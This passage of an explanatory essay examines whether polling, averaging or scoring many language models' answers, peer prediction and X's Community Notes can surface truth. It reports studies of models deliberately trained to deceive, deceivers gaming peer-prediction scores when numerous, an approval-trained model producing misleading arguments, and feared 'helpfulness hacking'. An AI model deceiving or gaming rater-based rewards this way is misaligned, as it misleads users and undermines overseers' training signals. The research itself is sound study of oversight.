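This works only if some respondents both know the truth and expect others to get it wrong. Twenty-five answers from one model probably don't contain such a group, because the dissenting answers come from the same network with the same knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, picking the opposite of what the rule chose was right 80% of the time, while on the other sets it was right about half the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on the exam questions, but the results for individual models range from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 4.0.

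The researchers also tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer. They gave the models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had them choose A, B, C or D after each one. Some pairs of models still agreed more than chance would predict, with correlations of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for each model's overall preference for certain letters, so these pairs must have tended to choose the same letter after the same string. Perhaps both models favoured a letter that appeared in the string. Models can therefore agree without sharing any relevant information, but the test doesn't measure how much such habits contribute to their errors on real questions.

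*Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the work, suggests that agreement may be a useful warning that a question needs extra checking, but in most tests disagreement is the better warning. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 63% on the remaining items. Agreement was evidence of truth, though much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been.

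### Where wrong answers scatter

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, got much better results from agreement between models. One model, Qwen3-235B, wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Then four models from different developers, including Qwen3-235B, each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates or each other's work. The system picked the candidate that matched the four models' most common answer. For comparison, Liu took the most common answer among the 12 candidates, and separately had a single model score the candidates. The last row of the table shows how often at least one candidate was right.

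| | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common candidate | 36.7% | 65.4% | 95.2% | 33.3% | 43.8% |
| One model's scores | 30.0% | 62.2% | 93.2% | 26.3% | 43.9% |
| Agreement across models | 56.7% | 72.6% | 96.6% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Best possible choice | 56.7% | 79.1% | 98.6% | 53.0% | 48.9% |

The first three columns show results on mathematics benchmarks. GPQA tests graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its 20-point gain amounts to six problems. But agreement across models also clearly helped on OlympiadBench, which has 674 problems.

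Part of the gain could have come from stronger models on the panel. To check this, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated answers from a single model of similar accuracy. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 across repeated answers from one model and 0.47 across models from different families.

These results are compatible with those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, because the outcome of a vote depends on whether the wrong answers match as well as on how often models are wrong. Models that are wrong on a yes-or-no question all give the same answer, but on a mathematics problem they may give many different ones. If the five independent judges in the earlier example, each right 40% of the time, never give the same wrong answer, two right answers are enough to win. The chance of getting at least two is 66%, compared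 with 32% for a correct majority on a yes-or-no question. In this respect, yes-or-no questions are the least favourable setting for polling, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable.

Liu puts this idea into a formula. If s is the probability that a wrong model gives one particular popular wrong answer, the probability that all M models agree on that answer is

s^M × (probability that all M are wrong).

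Suppose four models are all wrong on the same 20% of questions. If s is 0.9, they all give the same wrong answer on 13% of questions. If s is 0.3, they do so on only 0.16%. No method based on agreement can detect these cases, because the models also agree unanimously when they are right.

The measured rate of such unanimous errors was zero on AIME 2024, 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options. Unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, 76.9% on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. In the GPQA cases Liu inspected, the models shared a habit, such as reporting a quantity in the unit textbooks normally use.

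The figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro need some caution because the models' scores are surprisingly low. Liu's panel got 45.8% right on MMLU-Pro, although it included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 85.0% by itself in Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026). Unfinished or misread answers could explain such a gap, and they would make shared misconceptions look more common than they are.

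Wrong answers can also cluster in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues sampled 200 answers per problem and looked at problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. On a standard mathematics set, that answer made up 65–87% of the wrong responses. On the harder AIME problems, it made up 20–63%.

### Averaging estimates

When the answer is a number, developers can average the models' estimates instead of voting. For estimates xᵢ with average x̄ and a true value t,

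(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

When estimates are averaged, the result's squared error is never larger than their average squared error. Averaging helps more when some estimates are too high and others too low, because the errors partly cancel. If the true value is 100, estimates of 80 and 130 average to 105, which is off by 5. Estimates of 120 and 130 are individually off by the same amounts as the first pair, but they average to 125, which is off by 25.

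Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, averaged the probabilities that 15 models gave for 94 yes-or-no questions from a prediction market. The questions were all settled after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for information.

| | Brier score (always answering 50% scores 0.25) | Right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.313 | 51.1% | 0.498 |
| Weighted combination (logistic regression) | 0.241 | 57.4% | 0.633 |
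| Neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% | 0.657 |

The plain average did not separate events that happened from events that didn't. Douven then fitted two methods to the outcomes of 160 earlier questions, and both did better than the average. One of them, a logistic regression, gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others' rather than to the most accurate models. Nine of the 15 models had negative weights, so a higher probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast.

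The AUROC rose well above 0.5, so the improvement came from better judgement as well as less extreme probabilities. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because the logistic regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, and its lower Brier score came from large gains on a few questions. Fitting the weights also required known outcomes, which plain polling doesn't need.

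### A ceiling on combining models

If all the models are wrong on a fraction β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers, including voting, can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen tested 67 models on 330 problems from MATH-500 and found that all of them failed on 17. That makes β 5.2%, so even a perfect selector would get only 94.8% right. The best single model got 83.6%.

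The average correlation between pairs of models isn't enough to determine this limit. Suppose three models answer four equally common types of question. In one case, all three are wrong on the first type, and a different model is wrong on each of the other types. In another case, all three are right on the first type, and a different pair is wrong on each of the other types. In both cases, every model is wrong half the time and every pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. But all three are wrong together 25% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

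The ceiling also depends on the form of the question. When Chen gave models 79 GPQA questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right. Without the options, every model got the same 10 questions wrong (12.7%). Some of the correct multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, which raise the ceiling but don't help a selector identify the right answer.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions on Colombian law. A majority vote got 84.3% right, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

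Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively "know" the answers but that no vote can recover them. But the 98.4% figure doesn't show that the models know the answers, because if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Their claim that majority voting doesn't help is also too strong. The vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and nearly 10 points above the 15-model average of 74.6%. Someone who doesn't know which model is best would gain from voting, and identifying the best model requires a set of questions with known answers.

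Some of the hardest questions were about a document the models hadn't been given, or a court ruling too recent for their training data. On such questions, giving one model the document or ruling should help more than asking 15 more models.

Chen found that mixing models of unequal quality usually hurts. Across all 455 groups of three from 15 models, majority voting scored on average about 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below on easier ones. But when the models had similar accuracy, a mixed group of three beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

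### Using a different model as a check

Developers often have a second model check the first, and may choose one from another company in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this can achieve. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

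p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models accept 10% and 5% of false claims, and their errors are independent, both will accept 0.5% of them. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises this to about 2.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using both their answers and probes that classify claims as true or false from the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's own error rate mattered at least as much as the correlation, so a more accurate checker may be a better choice than one picked only because it comes from a different family.

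Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when we don't know the truth. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, both have made a mistake. But if they accept only the second claim, they are wrong without contradicting themselves, and this check misses the error.

### When models read each other's answers

Polling collects models' answers separately, whereas in a discussion models see one another's answers and can revise their own. Without a judge, the group's final view is whatever its members end up accepting. A discussion could spread a correct answer that one member has found, but it can also spread a mistake. Xu and colleagues found, for example, that agents agreeing on a wrong answer can overturn well-established ones. Votes taken after a discussion are also no longer independent.

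In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) respond to one another. Each model started with a stated probability that a claim was true, received another agent's probability, and then gave a revised one. The 45 claims included 15 true ones and 15 popular falsehoods, such as the myth that goldfish have a three-second memory.

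Between 22% and 68% of the revisions, depending on the model, fell outside the range of the two starting views, so the models weren't simply averaging what they heard. For example, an agent at 60% confidence that met one at 70% could end up below 60% or above 70%. Small shifts in one direction can add up. A group that starts at 30% confidence and gains 2 points per round will reach 90% after 30 rounds without anyone offering any evidence.

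Dhayalkar also ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds. The table shows results for the five larger models. The first two columns give the average shift in two agents' confidence after they exchanged views, and the last column gives the groups' final confidence in false claims.

| | Shift on true claims | Shift on false claims | Final confidence in false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +10.2 points | −1.5 points | 79% |
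| Qwen2.5-7B | +6.9 points | −2.5 points | 73% |
| Mistral-7B | +5.0 points | −8.4 points | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | +10.7 points | −4.0 points | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.7 points | −8.8 points | 14% |

Discussion made Llama-3.1-8B more confident in true claims and less confident in false ones. The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in both by almost the same amount, so they were agreeing regardless of whether the claims were true. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on the measured responses, the agents came to believe false claims for four of the eight models. The results depended heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the messages, but hardly at all on which agents could talk to each other.

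The groups of 12 discussed only two false claims, which may be why groups of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B ended up accepting them even though those models' average shift on false claims was slightly negative. The agents also exchanged only probabilities in short, prewritten messages. They couldn't quote a document, point out a faulty step or run a test, so the experiment measures how models respond to other agents' opinions, not to evidence. All the models were much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Size alone didn't predict the outcome, since groups of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the false claims that groups of the 7-billion-parameter one accepted. But the smaller model's groups also tended to reject a true claim, so it wasn't a better judge.

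## Can feedback from many parties be scored so that honesty pays?

A vote rewards whichever answer is most common, so it gives nobody a reason to report an unpopular belief. Economists have designed scoring rules that reward honesty even when nobody can check the answers, and researchers have adapted one of them, peer prediction, to language models. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, instead favours notes approved by people who usually disagree with one another. Both rules compute scores entirely from what the parties report, so a mistake that most of them share can still score well.

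### How peer prediction scores an answer

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, give models three roles. The source is the model whose answer is being scored. The target has answered the same question independently. The expert, which can be much weaker than either, estimates how likely the target's answer is, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. The source's score is

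log P(target's answer given source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

The source earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if an honest answer raises the expert's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, and loses 0.22 if a misleading answer lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4. An answer that doesn't help the expert earns nothing, so the source doesn't gain by being vague. The models swap roles until each has been the source for every other, and the researchers compare the totals.

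To get the probabilities, they show the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, labelled as the work of two students, Alice and Bob. They then add the new question and Alice's answer, and measure the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. The answers are typically several hundred words long, so the score depends more on the reasoning than on the final verdict.

This procedure doesn't use the correct answer. It relies on the idea that independent accounts of the same facts tend to match, while an invented account is little help in predicting anyone else's. Qiu and colleagues add that knowledge should help predict a target's answers even when the target lacks that knowledge. Someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who got it wrong can't predict the right solution.

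### What the theorem guarantees

The basic theorem assumes that each model privately holds an answer and that all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how those answers are related. It states that if everyone else is honest, no model can raise its expected score by reporting any answer but its own, and that no other equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone) gives any model a higher expected score. The experts score higher for more accurate probabilities, so they do best by reporting their true estimates.

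The proof uses the fact that, when everyone is honest, a source's expected score measures how much information its answer gives about the others' answers. Altering an answer can't add information, but it doesn't always remove any. Suppose every model swapped "true" and "false" in all its answers, and the experts knew it. Each answer would predict the others as well as before, and the scores would be the same. So honesty is one of the best equilibria, but not necessarily the only one. Burns and colleagues' consistency-based probe had a similar weakness.

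Models trained on different data won't share the same beliefs, so Qiu and colleagues prove a second theorem that doesn't assume they do. It requires many participants and experts drawn from the same population, and a limit on how far their beliefs differ. A model can then gain only a small amount by lying, and that amount shrinks as the number of participants and experts grows. Neither theorem covers models that coordinate their lies.

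The theorems also concern honesty and not truth, so a model that sincerely believes a falsehood does best by repeating it.

### Deceivers and weak experts

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged Llama-3.1-8B by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then tried to repair it with 120,000 pairs of answers, training it to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of which had instructions to deceive, and the only expert was a model with 135 million parameters. The questions covered 85 subjects, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

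The damaged model regained most of its lost accuracy. Training on 1-to-10 ratings from an ordinary model judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. But peer prediction training hardly changed a Llama model that hadn't been damaged. The training seems to have restored the damaged model's tendency to give answers it had already learned, without adding knowledge. Three of the four copies were honest, so the score could have worked partly by favouring the majority.

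In separate tests, the researchers measured how well each kind of score distinguished honest models from deceptive ones. Model judges did worse than chance against deceivers 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the gap was over 100-fold, and it generally worked better with a weaker expert. The researchers' explanation is that a strong expert can work out the answer and gains little from the source, while a weak one has to rely on the source, so its accuracy depends more on whether the source is honest. The result also held for the model that Wen and colleagues had trained for approval, whose misleading arguments came from RLHF rather than an instruction to lie.

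However, detecting deception is easier than detecting error. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the correctness of individual answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
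| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong label tend to be low even for a good measure, so how the correlations compare matters more than how large they are. Peer prediction did better with small experts, but the largest judge had the best result. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, wrong answers tended to get higher peer prediction scores. A developer would therefore have to choose the expert carefully, and Qiu and colleagues suggest using questions with known answers to do this.

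### Two parties with the same misconception

Suppose the question is whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the target wrongly says yes. A source that shares the misconception raises the expert's probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.8 and earns 0.47. A source that correctly says no lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4 and loses 0.22. These are the same numbers as before with truth and falsehood swapped, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. Measured correlations between language models' errors show that they often make the same mistakes.

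Qiu and colleagues' point about knowledge partly answers this. A source that explains why knuckle cracking is harmless, and mentions how common the myth is, could help the expert predict a target that believes the myth. This seems most plausible in subjects where a good solution shows where people make mistakes. The results fit that pattern. Across categories within a subject, average scores correlated with average accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge, where popular misconceptions probably matter most, the correlation was −0.56. Those misconceptions could explain the negative correlation, but the experiment did not isolate their effect.

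Deliberate deceivers can also score better when there are more of them. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive models scored worse than honest ones when there was one deceiver, but better when there were two or three. With a much smaller expert, honest models still scored better when there were two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. Even when deceivers scored higher, any one of them would generally have raised its own score by becoming honest, as the theorem predicts. But a developer who ranked answers by score in those cases would be rewarding deceptive answers.

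All these deceivers had access to the right answer, or were at least trying to avoid it. A direct test of the misconception problem would use questions where most participants sincerely share the same false belief, and check whether the few who know better score higher.

### How Community Notes finds agreement across divides

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". X uses these ratings to decide which notes to show to everyone. An early version required 84% of a note's ratings to be "helpful", so a large group of like-minded people could get a note shown by themselves.

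Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the programme's original title, describe the replacement. It models the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is how lenient the rater is, and iₙ is the quality of the note. The last term measures how well the viewpoints of the rater and the note match. The system has no data on anyone's politics. It estimates these values from the ratings alone by minimising the squared prediction errors, and people who tend to rate alike end up with similar viewpoint values, fᵤ. In practice, these correspond closely to the political left and right.

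Suppose 90 left-leaning raters (f = −1) and 10 right-leaning raters (f = 1) rate two notes as "helpful" (1) or "not helpful" (0). The general level is 0.4, and no rater is unusually lenient.

| | Left: helpful | Right: helpful | Overall | Note's viewpoint, fₙ | Note's quality, iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.5 |

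Both notes would have passed the 84% rule. Under the formula, viewpoint explains most of the support for Note A but none of the support for Note B. Note A's predicted rating is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 on the right. The 2022 version required a quality of at least 0.40 to show a note, so only Note B would appear.

The real system also penalises large values, and the penalty on quality and leniency was five times the penalty on viewpoint. The fitting procedure therefore attributes as much as it can to viewpoint before attributing anything to the note's quality. This makes the system less likely to show bad notes, but it also withholds some good ones.

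As in peer prediction, the formula has no term for truth. It can discount a falsehood that appeals to only one side, but not one that appeals to both. It will also withhold a true note that one side rejects.

### Are the chosen notes accurate?

Wojcik and colleagues tested the system with surveys. People who saw notes chosen by a formula of this kind were 41% less likely to agree with the post's main claim than people who saw no note, while notes chosen by the 84% rule reduced agreement by 22%. In a later survey, the reduction was 26%. The researchers called such notes "informative", but the surveys measured persuasion on the assumption that the notes were right, so a persuasive but wrong note would also have counted as a success.

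Studies that check the notes themselves have had mixed results. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a finding that medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter test to 634 health notes that the community had rated helpful. They had GPT-4.1 check whether the cited evidence was relevant and whether the note represented it faithfully. About 75% passed both checks, compared with 44% of notes rated unhelpful, so approval was a useful but imperfect sign of quality.

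A note can fail these checks and still be true. One such note disputed the claim that COVID-19 vaccines had given 90% of vaccinated people an irreversible heart condition, but it linked to a page about heart disease that never mentioned vaccines. Models that cite sources can likewise make true claims that their sources don't support. Two human experts also reviewed 89 notes that had relevant evidence but misrepresented it, and found unsupported claims, distorted details and conclusions that went beyond the source. Wu, Fu and colleagues conclude that raters mistake fluent writing for accuracy. They may be right, but they didn't vary the fluency of the notes, and raters may just not have opened the links.

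Notes on posts that are probably true offer another test of the ratings. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, to verify. Among posts that contributors had written notes to flag, at least one of those notes was displayed on 27.5% of the posts Grok judged false and 15.5% of those it judged true. The raters' choices therefore favored notes on posts Grok judged false, but were not very selective. However, Grok's verdicts may be wrong, and over a third of the displayed notes on posts it judged true addressed context or details rather than the central claim.

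Some of the notes' accuracy may come from sources outside the community. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to professional fact-checkers in 7% of the notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated unhelpful. Raters who reward good sources are combining social feedback with grounding in documents, so the formula alone can't explain the success of such notes.

The system also avoids errors by often showing no note at all. According to *Needs More Ratings*, 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never display any. Wu, Fu and colleagues found that 88% of health notes never received enough ratings for a verdict. Like a model that declines most questions, the system may be fairly reliable when it does show a note, but it leaves many falsehoods uncorrected.

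### Training models on the community's ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes training models on these ratings, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a note. The formula would then be used to estimate iₙ from those predictions, and that estimate would be the reward. A model trained on one group's approval can increase its reward by taking that group's side, but here that would raise the viewpoint term and not the reward.

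However, polished writing and an impressive list of sources appeal to both sides. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive and seemingly neutral but wrong. They also expect pressure towards bland, inoffensive notes. As one safeguard, they suggest having two models debate a note's merits before people rate it.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested AI-written notes on X but did not train a model on the ratings. Their system searched for evidence with Grok and wrote the notes with GPT-5-mini. It posted 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically central raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes. The advantage was smaller among raters further from the centre,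 especially on the right.

The reasons raters gave are better evidence about accuracy. Among ratings with some praise, 58.2% of those for AI notes credited the note with good sources, compared with 51.2% for human notes. Among ratings with some criticism, 24.0% of those for AI notes called the note incorrect, compared with 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters marked AI notes unhelpful less often, so they may also have called them incorrect less often overall. But these tags are raters' opinions, and nobody checked the notes against an independent record of the facts. Raters also called AI notes unnecessary more often (36.6% compared with 25.7%), often because the system had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim.

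By June 2026, X was using a version of Grok trained on the community's judgements to write Community Notes that people will find helpful (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*). This model and an ordinary Grok model form a system that wrote 41% of all notes proposed that month and 52% of those shown to the public. Another trained model rejects drafts that are unlikely to be rated helpful, and a further one deletes notes when early ratings look bad. X also limits how many notes an AI system may submit, based on its record with raters. A net success rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

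The system does consult some evidence. It can search the web, compare images in a post with those in the cited source, and decline to write a note when sources are lacking. But Miller and colleagues evaluate it by ratings, speed and views, not accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether training on ratings made the notes truer, or whether the helpfulness hacking that Li and colleagues feared has begun.

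Some evidence suggests that people's comments can correct factual errors. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. Grok adopted factual corrections and additional context much more readily than subjective judgements about whether a post needed a note. Ratings improved most after Grok accepted suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim. Revising a note in response to suggestions is closer to Schlangen's idea of answering objections than a rating alone is, though this study too measured success by helpfulness. These notes reached the public less often than notes written by people or by AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

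Human raters have blocked some clear mistakes. *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2025) describes an AI-written note that dated a news clip of a large protest in Boston to 2017. The clip was new, and raters never approved the note. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and a US senator repeated the false claim in a post he later deleted.

### Who should be on a panel of raters?

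Most developers use neither formula and instead combine labels from hired raters, often by taking the majority view. In 2015, the computer scientists Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against treating minority labels as noise. Disagreement may show that a sentence is ambiguous or that the question doesn't fit it, and a single "correct" label hides this. Kohli's test of nine models had this problem because it scored answers against majority views.

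Preserving disagreement among raters helps most when the question is about what words mean. On a factual question, such as whether knuckle cracking causes arthritis, if 60 of 100 raters say yes and the rest say no, the split accurately records their opinions, but a model that learned to state 60% confidence would be badly wrong. A developer needs to know whether raters read the claim differently or disagree about the facts, and can't tell from the vote counts.

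Wojcik and colleagues review research suggesting that a panel's make-up can affect its accuracy. In one experiment, ratings from small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. Well-informed crowdworkers did worse than professional fact-checkers in one comparison, but a large enough panel of informed crowdworkers outperformed three expert journalists in another.

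Expertise in a subject may matter less than the habit of checking. Professional fact-checkers evaluated websites better than historians with doctorates, and the proposed reason is that the fact-checkers left the page to see what other sources said about it. A politically mixed panel that reads only the note itself can cancel out partisan errors, but it will miss a mistake that all its members find plausible.

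These comparisons measured people's judgements, not the accuracy of models trained on them. To measure that accuracy, researchers could train copies of one model on different ratings of the same answers. The ratings would come from a one-sided panel, a balanced panel and a panel of experts, with and without time to check sources. Researchers would then need to test each copy on claims whose truth is independently known, and separately ask people across the political spectrum how acceptable they found its replies.
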